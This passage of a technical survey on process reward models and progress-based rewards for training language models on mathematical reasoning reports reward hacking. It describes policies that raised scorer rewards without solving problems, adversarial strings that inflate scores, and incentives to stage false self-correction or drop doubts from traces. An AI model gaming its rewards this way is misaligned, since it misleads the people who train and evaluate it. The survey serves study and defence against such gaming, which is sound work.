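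Hard labels can also erase differences that matter in this field. If rollouts from trace A in the running example succeed at least half the time from every cut, each of its steps has at least a 99.6% chance of getting a "good" label. Nearly every step of trace B does too, so these labels don't train a scorer to distinguish a gradual solution from one that was settled at the start.

Soft labels avoid this distortion because their average equals the rollout value $V$ for any number of rollouts $K$. They are still noisy, with a standard error of $\sqrt{V(1-V)/K}$. With eight rollouts, this is 0.18 at a value of 0.5 and 0.11 at a value of 0.1. Steps with values near 0.5 therefore need more rollouts than steps with values near 0 or 1 for the same precision.

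*From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) allocates rollouts accordingly. The method draws six from each step, estimates the uncertainty, and continues until it is low enough or the total reaches 32. On average, this took 20 rollouts for steps with estimated values between 0.4 and 0.6, and about 7 for steps below 0.2 or above 0.8. Earlier methods used a fixed 16 for every step. By the formula above, 20 rollouts at a value of 0.5 and 7 at a value of 0.1 both give a standard error of about 0.11, so the method roughly equalizes precision across steps. However, a step with a true value of 0.3 has a 12% chance of failing in all six of its first rollouts, and a rule that stops when early results agree may then record a value of zero.

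Ma and colleagues trained a scorer on about 200,000 solutions labeled this way. They tested it with beam search, which writes several candidate steps at a time and keeps the highest-scoring ones. With the model GLM-4-9B, average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks was 32.2%, compared with 30.1% for a scorer trained on human labels. Some of the training problems came from MATH500, one of the four benchmarks, but this overlap explains little of the difference, because nearly all of the gain came from another benchmark, OmniMATH. On the other three, the two scorers were within a point of each other. Because the scorers learned from different solutions as well as different labels, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adaptive sampling.

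Even with good labels, the trained scorer may not predict success well. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that a process reward model poorly approximated the probability of success. The tree-search method with the best average rank used only the scores for finished solutions, not those for intermediate steps. Sun and colleagues found their scorer less accurate on early steps than on late ones, which they attribute to greater uncertainty about how an early step will turn out. They adjust each early score toward the score of the step that follows it in a simulated continuation.

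### What the label measures

With unlimited rollouts, the soft label would equal the rollout value, but it still would not show whether the step is correct. A wrong step scores well if the model usually notices the mistake later, and a correct step scores badly if the model usually goes wrong afterwards. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), Liu, Xu and colleagues therefore separate labels that estimate a step's value from labels that record its correctness.

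*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each error. A scorer trained on rollout labels gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treated 481 as prime while factoring 10101, although 481 is 13 times 37. On another problem, it gave only 40.3 to a step that correctly converted the base-3 number 212 to 23.

To measure how common such errors are, Xie and colleagues compared hard labels with human judgments of the same steps. The two agreed on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps, depending on which of seven models generated the rollouts. A larger model did not help. Agreement was 63.1% for a general model with 32 billion parameters and 65.5% for a mathematics model with 1.5 billion. One likely reason is that a stronger model recovers from more mistakes, so more wrong steps lead to a right answer.

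Their remedy has two stages. In the labeling stage, another language model reads each successful rollout and judges whether it explicitly corrected the step in question. If it did, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. For example, if three of eight rollouts succeed but all three first retract the step, the hard label changes from 1 to 0. If only two of them retract it, the label stays at 1 because one rollout succeeded without any correction. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, agreement with human annotators rose, but only to between 66.7% and 69.3%.

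The second stage addresses correct steps that got bad labels because the model failed later on. A judge can't detect these, since a later failure doesn't show that the earlier step was sound. Xie and colleagues train a scorer on the corrected labels and use it to rescore every step. Where the score differs from the label by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label. They retrain and repeat this with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The method assumes that a large disagreement usually means the label is wrong, which they justify by the low level of noise left after the first stage. That low level is hard to reconcile with three disputed labels in ten. The procedure also can't repair a mistake that the scorer has already learned from its labels.

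The results still improved at both stages. ProcessBench is a set of solutions in which people have marked the first error, if there is one. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of how often a scorer finds the first error in a flawed solution and how often it accepts a fully correct one. The last column of the table shows results from a different test, in which the scorer picks one of eight answers written by a 14-billion-parameter model.

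| Labels used for training | ProcessBench F1 | First errors found (MATH) | Correct solutions accepted (MATH) | Accuracy when picking from eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout labels | 30.4 | 21.5% | 77.8% | 71.5% |
| After the judge's corrections | 44.3 | 41.9% | 78.5% | 74.7% |
| After repeated rescoring | 57.4 | 55.2% | 79.8% | 75.9% |

On MATH, nearly all the improvement came from finding more errors, while the acceptance rate for correct solutions barely moved. One would expect this if the scorer had learned from the original labels to accept any mistake the model could recover from. The 14-billion-parameter model was right 72.7% of the time when it gave a single answer, and 75.8% when the most common of eight answers won. The last column shows that picking answers with the uncorrected scorer was worse than using no scorer, and that the best version only matched a simple vote. Xie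 and colleagues did not use any of these scorers to train a model by reinforcement learning.

Whether the mismatch between value and correctness is noise depends on what the label is for. Someone checking a proof needs to know that 481 is not prime. A model that reports its chance of finishing correctly should account for its own ability to recover, so the rollout value is the right target for that report. A scorer trained on accurate soft labels therefore learns how likely the model is to finish correctly, which is relevant to honest self-assessment, but it doesn't learn whether the written argument is valid.

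Judging steps directly can cause the opposite error. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward that depended on a judge checking every factual claim in the trace. Results improved on questions about a supplied document but got worse on LongFact, a test of open-ended factual answers. The researchers suspect the judge treated tentative or later-corrected statements as final errors. A reward like this could also teach a model to leave its doubts and abandoned attempts out of the trace, making it cleaner but less faithful.

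### Whether step-by-step supervision should help

The usual argument for step labels is that a reward for each step shows where the reasoning went wrong, whereas an outcome reward shows only that something did. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask how much data this extra detail actually saves. They assume a fixed collection of traces, each with a known total reward that is the sum of hidden step rewards. A learner can fit a function $\hat r$ that assigns a reward to every step so that the sums match the known totals, and then train on those fitted rewards. For any policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing the next step), they prove that

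$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true expected reward, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is its expected reward under the fitted function. $H$ is the number of steps, $N$ the number of traces, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward functions, and $\delta$ the probability that the bound fails. $C$ measures how well the data cover the policy's behavior. It is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of a pair's frequency under the policy to its frequency in the data.

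Methods given the true step rewards also need data in proportion to $C$. Learning from outcomes alone therefore needs more data by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps. Earlier analyses suggested a much larger gap because they compared the frequencies of whole traces. If a new policy makes each of 30 choices twice as likely as the old policy did, it makes the whole trace $2^{30}$, or about a billion, times as likely. The ratio for a single state can stay small if many different traces pass through it.

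Traces written by a language model do not share states in this way, because the state is all the text so far. The last state therefore contains the entire trace, and $C$ can also reach a billion. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they apply their result to a method that trains language models on preferences. Under the theorem, the two kinds of supervision are still comparable, but its guarantees for both are weak for ordinary token-by-token generation.

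Their other result applies to rollout labels. Suppose a model can start a problem with an exact method or a shortcut. The exact method always works if the model carries it out correctly, which the current model does only 20% of the time. The shortcut gives the right answer 80% of the time, whatever the model does next. The current model picks each option half the time, so its accuracy is 50%.

If training rewards each step with its rollout value under the current model, a properly executed exact method gets $0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2$ and the shortcut gets $0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6$. Training then favors the shortcut, although it is right less often. If training instead rewards each step with its advantage, which is the change in value the step brings, the exact method gets $(0.2-0.5)+(1.0-0.2) = 0.5$ and the shortcut gets $(0.8-0.5)+(0.8-0.8) = 0.3$, so training favors the exact method. The intermediate values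 cancel, so each total is the final chance of success minus the chance at the start.

Jia and colleagues prove the general result that rewarding advantages, measured under any policy, leaves the best policy unchanged. They also construct a case in which the policy that maximizes summed raw rollout values loses at least a third of the maximum possible reward, and they list *Math-Shepherd* among the methods that use raw values. Their guarantee for advantages weakens as the estimates become less accurate, which matters because trained scorers predict success poorly. Some methods avoid a trained scorer and compute progress bonuses from the model's own answers.

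Liu and colleagues conclude that process reward models are often better than outcome reward models at choosing among finished solutions, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where they may lead to severe reward hacking. Reward hacking occurs when the model being trained raises its reward without getting better at the intended task.

### Training a policy on step scores

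In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a scorer is the only source of reward. They used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME. The reward came from Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B in one run and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in the other. They also tracked the accuracy of the answers, which did not affect the reward.

With the Skywork scorer, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero and peaked at 3% to 4%, or about one of the 30 AIME problems set each year. The policy learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions. With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had stopped attempting the problems and always wrote "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The paper's abstract reports rewards above 0.9 with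 accuracy below 4%, but in the detailed results only the Qwen run clearly passes 0.9.

To find out what the Skywork scorer was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME without changing the mathematics. The original policy's solutions had an average score of 0.246, and the trained policy's had 0.641. Rewording lowered the latter to 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared was therefore

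$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} \approx 43\%$$

They attribute this share to style. Rewording by itself is unlikely to explain the drop, since in a separate test it lowered the score of ordinary solutions by only 0.02 on average, although that test used the larger 7-billion-parameter Skywork scorer. The other 57% of the gain remained after rewording. Accuracy on the training problems had hardly changed, so this part doesn't reflect better mathematics either, and the scorer was apparently also rewarding content that looked like progress.

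The separate test included changes that should have lowered the scores sharply. Removing the question lowered the average score by 0.07 for Qwen and 0.20 for Skywork. A score that barely drops without the question can't depend much on whether the solution answers it. Inserting a false assumption lowered the average score by 0.78 for Qwen but only 0.15 for Skywork.

The policy could solve almost none of the problems at the start, so in most groups every response would have been wrong, and even an exact outcome reward would have given GRPO very little to learn from. Tiwari and colleagues did not train a policy on that reward for comparison. Their results show that a policy can obtain a high score without solving problems, but not that the same scorers would ruin a model that could already solve many of them.

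These failures were not all due to branching, so the scorers' labels also matter. According to Tiwari and colleagues, the Skywork scorer estimates the probability of success. They used only its score after the last step as the reward, so it worked as an outcome reward model in this experiment. Xie and colleagues group it with scorers that used other training methods or stronger supervision, not with those trained on plain rollout labels. The Qwen scorer was trained on rollout labels, but only after additional filtering, and its task is to find the first wrong step.

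This difference explains the empty responses. A sentence that announces an intention to solve the problem contains no error, so a scorer that checks for errors correctly accepts it. Its true rollout value would have been close to zero, since this policy almost never solved an AIME problem from any starting point. Scoring for correctness can therefore reward empty responses. Scoring for value can instead reward mistakes that the model later repairs, and Xie and colleagues' label corrections reduce this risk, but they also bring the scorer closer to one that rewards empty responses.

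### Attempts to repair step rewards

Minimum-step credit sets a trace's reward to its lowest step score instead of the sum of its step scores. With a sum, ten steps at 0.9 give a reward of 9 and twenty give 18, so a model can raise its reward by padding. Taking the minimum gives both traces 0.9, and a single step at 0.2 lowers the reward to 0.2 however good the other steps are. *Math-Shepherd* already ranked finished solutions by their lowest step score, although its reinforcement learning gave a reward at each step.

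Tiwari and colleagues provide some evidence on how well the minimum resists exploitation. They searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions, then tested the strings on new problems. The average score rose from 0.305 to 0.924 for the small Skywork scorer, which they read only at the last step, and fell from 0.287 to 0.245 for the Qwen scorer, which they read at its lowest-scoring step. They credit the minimum for Qwen's resistance. But the average for the larger Skywork scorer, which they read without a minimum, rose only from 0.320 to 0.377. They also placed the strings after the solution for Skywork and before it for Qwen, so the scorer's size or the strings' position may explain part of the difference.

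Scoring a response by its lowest-scoring step did not help during reinforcement learning. The run whose responses collapsed to a single sentence used this method, and a response with one harmless step gets a perfect score under it. Minimum-step credit removes the incentive to pad a trace with good steps, but it encourages the model to write as few steps as possible. It needs to be combined with some reward for reaching an answer.

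Gating by correctness provides that reward. Step scores count only if the final answer is right, and wrong responses get zero. Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining step scores with an outcome check but did not test this. At the 4% accuracy they reported, with scores no higher than 1, the average gated reward could not have exceeded 0.04, so neither exploit would have produced a high average reward. On problems the model never solves, however, the gated reward is always zero, so the step scores no longer provide guidance, which was the main reason to use them.

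The step scores also still determine the ranking of correct responses under a gate. Suppose a group has two wrong responses and two correct ones, with step scores of 0.9 and 0.5 for the correct ones. The gated rewards are 0.9, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the GRPO advantages are about 1.46, 0.40, −0.93 and −0.93. The first correct response gets more than three times as much credit as the second. If the step scores reflect style, training will still push the model toward that style, but more slowly and only among correct responses.

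Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) instead change how the scorer learns. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, they train a language model to read a solution, reason about it in writing, label each step, and then decide whether the final answer is right. The reward depends only on that decision. Since GRPO gives the same advantage to every token in a response, it also reinforces the reasoning and step labels that led to a correct decision. If checking the steps helps the model judge the answer, it should get better at checking steps without step labels in its training data.

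They compared this method with others on ProcessBench, starting from the same 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

| Scorer | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 63.8 |
| Rollout labels with noise reduction | 61.7 |
| Outcome-only training with written reasoning | 77.7 |

Training on cleaned-up rollout labels left the model slightly worse at finding errors than it was when only prompted to look for them. Outcome-only training raised its score by 13.9 points with just 3,200 labeled solutions, and a version of the model that reasons at greater length reached 85.2. When the model gave its labels without written reasoning, training raised the score by only 0.7 points. Gains were smaller on multi-turn tool-use tasks, where a failure often comes from something the model didn't do rather than from an identifiable wrong step.

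Outcome-only training does not guarantee that a model learns to check the steps, either. When Fan and colleagues trained an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it quickly got better at judging final answers, but its ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined. They suggest that it had found a shortcut for predicting whether a solution was wrong without working out where. A version of the same model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved on both measures and kept its gains. Both runs used the same reward, and the difference showed up only in a test on human-marked steps, which were not used in training.

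## Rewards for progress between two points of a trace

A policy can learn to get high scores from a trained scorer without solving the problem. One way to avoid this is to measure success directly at two cuts in the trace, instead of using a scorer, and reward the text between them based on the difference. Most such methods measure success with forced answers, which take less compute than rollouts.

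### Meta reinforcement fine-tuning

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, first examined a weakness in existing models, using traces from a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They divided each trace into episodes of at least three steps, starting a new episode where a step opened with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". On 40 competition problems, they stopped the model after every fifth episode, told it to answer from its reasoning so far, and sampled eight answers.

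In traces with 6 to 10 episodes, accuracy rose as the model kept reasoning, but in traces with 41 to 45, further episodes often didn't improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. A majority vote over forced answers from an earlier prefix was often more accurate than further reasoning.

Qu and colleagues describe this waste as regret. At each episode, regret is the gap between the best achievable success rate and the accuracy of the model's forced answers, and the gaps add up over the trace. The best achievable rate is unknown, so their method, meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT), rewards progress instead. If $c$ is the text so far and $z_j$ is the next episode, the bonus is

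$$r_{\text{prg}}(z_j; c) = J(\mu(\cdot \mid c, z_j)) - J(\mu(\cdot \mid c))$$

Here $\mu$ is the policy that guesses an answer from an unfinished trace, and $J$ is how often its guess is right. In the experiments, $\mu$ was the model itself, answering with its thinking section closed. Measuring $J$ requires the correct answer. Training maximizes the outcome reward plus a weight $\alpha$ times the sum of these bonuses.

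The method has two versions. The first fine-tunes the model on its own best traces. It forces 20 answers at each prefix, keeps the prefix with the most cumulative progress, and trains on that prefix followed by a correct answer. The second uses reinforcement learning. It cuts a trace after a random number of episodes and samples completions from that prefix. Half of the completions answer immediately, and the other half continue reasoning. Suppose 40% of the immediate answers are right and 80% of the continued ones are. The group's mean reward is then 0.6, so continued completions get 0.2 more than the mean on average. If both halves are right 90% of the time, continuing gets no extra reward.

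The reinforcement learning version of MRT improved accuracy slightly. On DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small model already trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, average accuracy over five benchmarks was 54.5% before further training, 55.0% after GRPO and 55.9% after MRT. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 44.9%, 46.0% and 47.1%. Qu and colleagues correctly describe MRT's gain as two to three times GRPO's, but the two methods' accuracies differ by only about one percentage point. MRT also used tokens 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficiently as GRPO, but it needed more computation during training, and Qu and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal total compute.

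To check whether regret had fallen, they set the best achievable rate to 1 and measured the area above the forced-answer curve at different token budgets. MRT had the smallest area, even when they made the models reason for twice as long as in training. Sivakumaran and colleagues, however, treat a small area as a warning sign. Lower regret shows that the model can answer sooner, but not that its reasoning contributes more to the answer.

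### Telescoping and potential-based shaping

Let $V_0, V_1, \ldots, V_n$ be the success rates at successive cuts. Their differences add up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}(V_k - V_{k-1}) = V_n - V_0$$

because the values in between cancel, as they did for step advantages. The sum is said to telescope. A trace cannot raise its total by adding empty steps or by swinging up and down, since only the first and last values count.

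This property is the basis of potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. A potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to every state. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) gives the bonus for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ as

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which later rewards are discounted. Over $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If every finished trace has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. All responses to the same question then get the same total bonus, so the policy that was best without the bonus is still best with it.

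Progress rewards usually give the finished trace a nonzero potential. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), the potential is a trained model's score for the trace so far, and the bonuses add up to the score of the finished response. When the total bonus varies between responses, as it does here, large enough bonuses could give a high-scoring wrong response more reward than a low-scoring right one, unless something else in the reward prevents this.

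Forced answers mostly avoid this problem. At the end of a trace, the forced answer nearly always matches the model's own final answer, so $V_n$ is close to the chance that the response is right. Adding the outcome reward then gives an expected total of about $(1+\alpha)V_n - \alpha V_0$, which is the outcome reward on a larger scale minus a constant for the question. A model could increase this total by getting worse at answering without reasoning, which lowers $V_0$, but GRPO does little to reinforce this because the responses in a group share the same starting point.

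If the whole-trace total is only the outcome reward, any benefit must come from how credit is divided among the steps. MRT's objective scores each episode separately, starting from a prefix that an earlier version of the model wrote. An episode gets no credit for what later episodes achieve, so the intermediate values no longer cancel, and training favors episodes that make the model's next forced answer more accurate. This can speed up progress, but it can also undervalue planning. In the base-16 example, an episode that ended with the decision to convert to decimal would have received no credit, because the forced answers had not yet improved.

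*SHAPE* (2026) describes MRT's progress reward as "not hackable". This is reasonable for exact differences summed over a whole trace, but the classical guarantee covers a fixed potential. The potential here is forced-answer accuracy, which changes as the model trains. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* notes that guarantees for changing potentials need additional structure, and that bonuses at every step can favor longer runs.

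### Losing ground and regaining it

Suppose the success rate at four successive cuts is 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9. Three simple rules reward this trace differently.

| Rule | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain differences | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Positive differences only | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Gains over the running best | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A trace that went straight from 0.2 to 0.6 to 0.9 would receive a reward of 0.7 under all three rules. Counting only positive differences therefore adds 0.3 to the reward when a trace loses progress and then regains it. This gives the model an incentive to introduce a confusion and then resolve it, which a reader might well mistake for careful self-correction.

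Rewarding gains over the running best removes this incentive but doesn't penalize later losses. A trace that rises from 0.2 to 0.9 and then falls to 0.3 still receives 0.7, whereas plain differences would give it 0.1. The running-best rule therefore needs a separate check that the final answer is right.

Estimation error makes the positive-only rule worse. Suppose the true success rate stays at 0.5 throughout a trace and the researcher estimates it from 20 forced answers at each cut. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.11, so two neighboring estimates usually differ slightly by chance. The positive-only rule rewards the rises without penalizing the falls, which adds about 0.06 per step on average. After 16 steps with no progress, the total reward is about 1.0, the same as for a trace whose success rate climbs from 0 to 1. The running-best rule would give a total of about 0.2, and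 plain differences would average zero.

Normalization can also prevent the differences from canceling. Suppose two traces each gain 0.7, one in three steps and the other in seven, and the training code subtracts an average gain of 0.2 from every step. Their totals become 0.1 and −0.7, so the subtraction acts as a penalty on each step. Scaling steps by different amounts also prevents canceling, because a fall at one step no longer offsets an equal rise at another.

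### Variants of the progress bonus

Four later methods change what the researcher measures at a cut or how the bonus depends on that measurement. In all four, the model being trained answers its own probes, and training requires a known correct answer.

**Learning to Think.** Wang, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Think*, use MRT's difference in success rates and subtract a penalty. They call the difference an information gain, because it approximates how much an episode reduces uncertainty about the answer. The penalty is meant to discourage the model from absorbing redundant information. In the approximation they use, it is the square of

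$$(\tilde\theta_k - \tilde\theta_{k-1})^\top \nabla_{\tilde\theta_k} \log \pi_\theta(z_k \mid s_k)$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is a compressed version of the model's parameters, $s_k$ is the text so far and $z_k$ is the new episode. The penalty is large when the parameter change associated with an episode strongly affects the probability of that episode.

Average accuracy on the two models used for MRT was 57.8% and 49.2%, each about two points above MRT. The models also used about half as many tokens as they did after outcome-reward training. But the accuracy figures for GRPO and MRT are identical to those Qu and colleagues published, so they were probably copied rather than taken from new runs. Some of the two-point difference may therefore come from other differences in the training setup.

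**PACR.** The progressively ascending confidence reward, which Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *PACR*, introduced, requires no sampled answers. After each step, the researcher appends an answer stem and reads the probability the model gives to the correct answer $Y$. The gain from step $h_k$ is

$$C_k = \log p(Y \mid q, h_1, \ldots, h_k) - \log p(Y \mid q, h_1, \ldots, h_{k-1})$$

where $q$ is the question. In one trace, the step that introduced Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's roots to its coefficients, had a gain of 4.83. It made the correct answer about 125 times as probable.

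The sparse version of PACR rewards a trace for the fraction of its steps that have a positive gain, regardless of the gain's size. A trace with nine tiny rises and one large fall would score 0.9. The dense version credits each step with its own gain plus the discounted sum of all later gains. At each step number, it then rescales these sums to run from 0 to 1 across the responses in the group.

This rescaling can reward a loss followed by a recovery. Suppose a second response goes through 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, and there is no discounting. From the second step onward, both it and the original sequence rise from 0.6 to 0.9, so the original is not penalized for its drop to 0.3. From the third step onward, the original rises from 0.3 to 0.9, while the second response rises only from 0.6 to 0.9. In a group of just these two, the original gets a credit of 1 for its third step and the second response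 gets 0. Discounting would penalize the drop, but the original would still get more credit for the recovery.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, dense PACR averaged 52.6% accuracy over five benchmarks, compared with 49.6% for Dr. GRPO. Its gains on two other models were 2.5 and 3.0 points, while the sparse version gained 0.7 to 1.4 points. Most of the dense version's improvement on Qwen2.5-Math-7B came from the 2024 AIME, where it solved four more of the 30 problems, a gain of 13.3 points. The average gain on the other four benchmarks was about 0.4 points.

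Yoon and colleagues also tried subtracting the group average instead of rescaling, so that steps with below-average gains received negative credit. Accuracy rose faster at first but leveled off at a lower value. They suggest that penalizing weak steps made the model stop exploring too soon. Neither version has the guarantee of potential-based shaping, but a reward can evidently improve accuracy without it.

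**SPAE.** Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Step Potential Advantage Estimation*, sample five answers of at most ten tokens at the end of every step. They measure the model's confidence from how concentrated its token probabilities are, and its correctness from the probability it gives to the correct answer. With both on a scale from 0 to 1, the potential is

$$\Phi = 1.5\,\text{Acc}\cdot\text{Conf} + 0.5\,\text{Acc} - \text{Conf}$$

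The potential is 1 when the model is confident and right, −1 when it is confident and wrong, and near 0 when it is unsure and has not found the answer. Becoming surer of a wrong answer therefore counts as negative progress.

Wu and colleagues cite the 1999 work on shaping as their inspiration, but instead of using the plain changes in potential, they rescale them across the training batch, exponentiate them, and subtract the batch average. Exponentiating gives large increases extra weight, so a recovery can add more reward than the preceding loss removed. However, each step receives credit only for its own change, so training still discourages the step that lowered the potential. A second rule gradually reduces the outcome credit for steps written after the potential has passed 0.9, when the model has effectively solved the problem.

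On a 7-billion-parameter distilled model, the method averaged 63.9% accuracy over six benchmarks, compared with 62.7% for DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and its responses were 17% shorter. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the difference in accuracy was under 0.1 points. The reward for changes in potential accounted for most of the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy gain, since removing it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Removing the rule for solved problems barely affected accuracy but lengthened responses by about 700 tokens.

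Wu and colleagues also counted wrong responses that had at some point passed a potential of 0.9. The share of such responses fell from 8.1% before training to 2.7% after. This is encouraging, but the measure relies on the same potential that the training rewarded. To check the potential itself, they asked a much larger model to mark where each solution was first complete. In 86% of traces, it marked the step at which the potential passed 0.9.

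**Stepwise Penalization.** Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, reward gains over the running best. They divide a trace into chunks of about 350 tokens and compute $\ell_k$, the average log-probability per token of the correct answer after chunk $k$. The bonus is

$$\Delta_k = \max\Big(0,\ \ell_k - \max_{j<k}\ell_j\Big)$$

This rule is meant to stop redundant later steps from receiving "spurious credit". Only responses with a correct final answer get step rewards, so a trace that finds the right answer and then abandons it gets none. The method also penalizes long responses and applies most of the penalty to the chunks with the smallest gains.

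The accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model rose from 47.7% to 53.4%, and its responses became 64% shorter. Training with an outcome reward and a length penalty on the whole response raised accuracy to 48.6%. Step rewards without any length penalty raised it to 52.5%, so most of the gain did not depend on the penalty. When Li and colleagues removed the outcome reward and trained on step signals alone, accuracy fell to 45.4%, below where the model started.

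The table gives one comparison for each method. The benchmarks and models differ, so the rows do not rank the methods.

| Method | What the researcher measures at each cut | Comparison method | Its accuracy | Accuracy with progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRT | Share of forced answers that are right | GRPO | 46.0% | 47.1% |
| Learning to Think | Chance of a right answer | GRPO | 46.0% | 49.2% |
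| PACR, dense | Log-probability of the correct answer | Dr. GRPO | 49.6% | 52.6% |
| SPAE | Correctness and confidence of short answers | DAPO | 62.7% | 63.9% |
| Stepwise Penalization | Log-probability of the correct answer | Outcome reward with length penalty | 48.6% | 53.4% |

None of the five papers reports a model that learned to lose progress so that it could be rewarded for regaining it. Some of the reward rules create an incentive to do this, but whether models act on it is unknown. SPAE counts responses that solve the problem but end in a wrong answer, so its count would miss responses that lose progress and then recover.

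### What the model learns from a progress reward

A progress reward makes the model more likely to write text that improves its next answer, whether that text is a real deduction or an early guess. If the model writes a correct guess in the middle of its trace, the probability of the correct answer jumps and the step earns a large bonus, even if nothing earlier in the trace supports the guess.

A proof in the PACR paper shows how close the two cases are. Yoon and colleagues apply Bayes' rule to the gain and get

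$$C_k = \log\frac{p(h_k \mid q, Y, h_1, \ldots, h_{k-1})}{p(h_k \mid q, h_1, \ldots, h_{k-1})}$$

The reward for a step is therefore large when the model would have been much more likely to write that step had it already known the answer. The paper proves that if the model knows the answer, the average gain is zero or positive, and it treats such steps as faithful reasoning. But the proof also applies to a justification that the model writes after the fact. It shows that text written with knowledge of the answer raises confidence in the answer on average, whether or not the model used that text to find it.

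Their other evidence is more favorable. GPT-5 sorted traces with right answers into those with coherent reasoning and those that relied on flawed or irrelevant steps, and the coherent ones had a higher share of rising steps. However, they made this comparison on existing models. A model rewarded for rising steps may find ways to produce them other than coherent reasoning, which could weaken the relationship.

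*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) defines progress as a fall in the entropy, or spread, of the model's answers. A rise in confidence from 50% to 90% lowers entropy by the same amount whether the answer is right or wrong, so only the paper's separate outcome reward distinguishes the two cases.

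They used this reward to train models not to give in when users wrongly challenge a correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B kept its correct answer in 59.6% of these cases, compared with 45.2% after GRPO. It also accepted 79.6% of valid corrections, compared with 50.2% after GRPO, so the improvement did not come from rejecting every challenge. The gain depended heavily on the tree search that produced the training traces. With traces chosen by best-of-N sampling instead, the model kept its correct answer in only 44.6% of cases.

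In all of these methods, the researcher measures the model's progress without requiring the model to state it. At the third cut of the worked sequence, where the success rate has fallen to 0.3, the model could write either that it is nearly done or that it is lost. Both remarks would earn the same reward if they had the same effect on its later answers. A model may still develop a sense of its own progress, since knowing when a problem is solved would help it decide when to stop, but the reward doesn't require the trace to express that knowledge accurately.

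## Training models to answer from shorter reasoning

Models often keep reasoning long after they could have answered correctly. Several methods therefore reward a model for answering correctly from less of its reasoning. Their main purpose is to save computation, but they also train the model, or a small add-on, to detect when the model has reasoned enough.

The simplest method is a length limit. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, ran GRPO with an ordinary outcome reward but discarded everything after the first $L$ tokens before checking the answer. They did not force an answer at the limit, so the model had to learn to finish within it. They lowered the limit in rounds, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000.

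A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 went from an average of 10,355 tokens per response to 3,574 across four mathematics benchmarks, and its accuracy rose from 56.8% to 57.4%. Two models that had already been through reinforcement learning lost some accuracy. DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview's responses became 43% shorter and its accuracy fell from 65.7% to 63.2%, while QwQ-32B's responses became 49% shorter and its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 82.4%. When tested without the limit, the distilled model still averaged 5,631 tokens per AIME problem, so it had not simply learned to stop at 2,000.

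### Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation

Silvestri and Cetin (2026), in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, train a model to give the answer it would have reached later. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, writes a full trace $r$ and an answer $y$ to a question $x$. The method keeps a random fraction of the trace, anywhere from none to all of it, as the prefix $\bar r$. A second copy, the student, reads only the prefix and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the answer tokens:

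$$\mathcal{L} = \text{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x, r)\ \|\ p_{\text{student}}(y \mid x, \bar r)\big)$$

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The method uses no answer key, so the student also learns to reproduce the teacher's mistakes.

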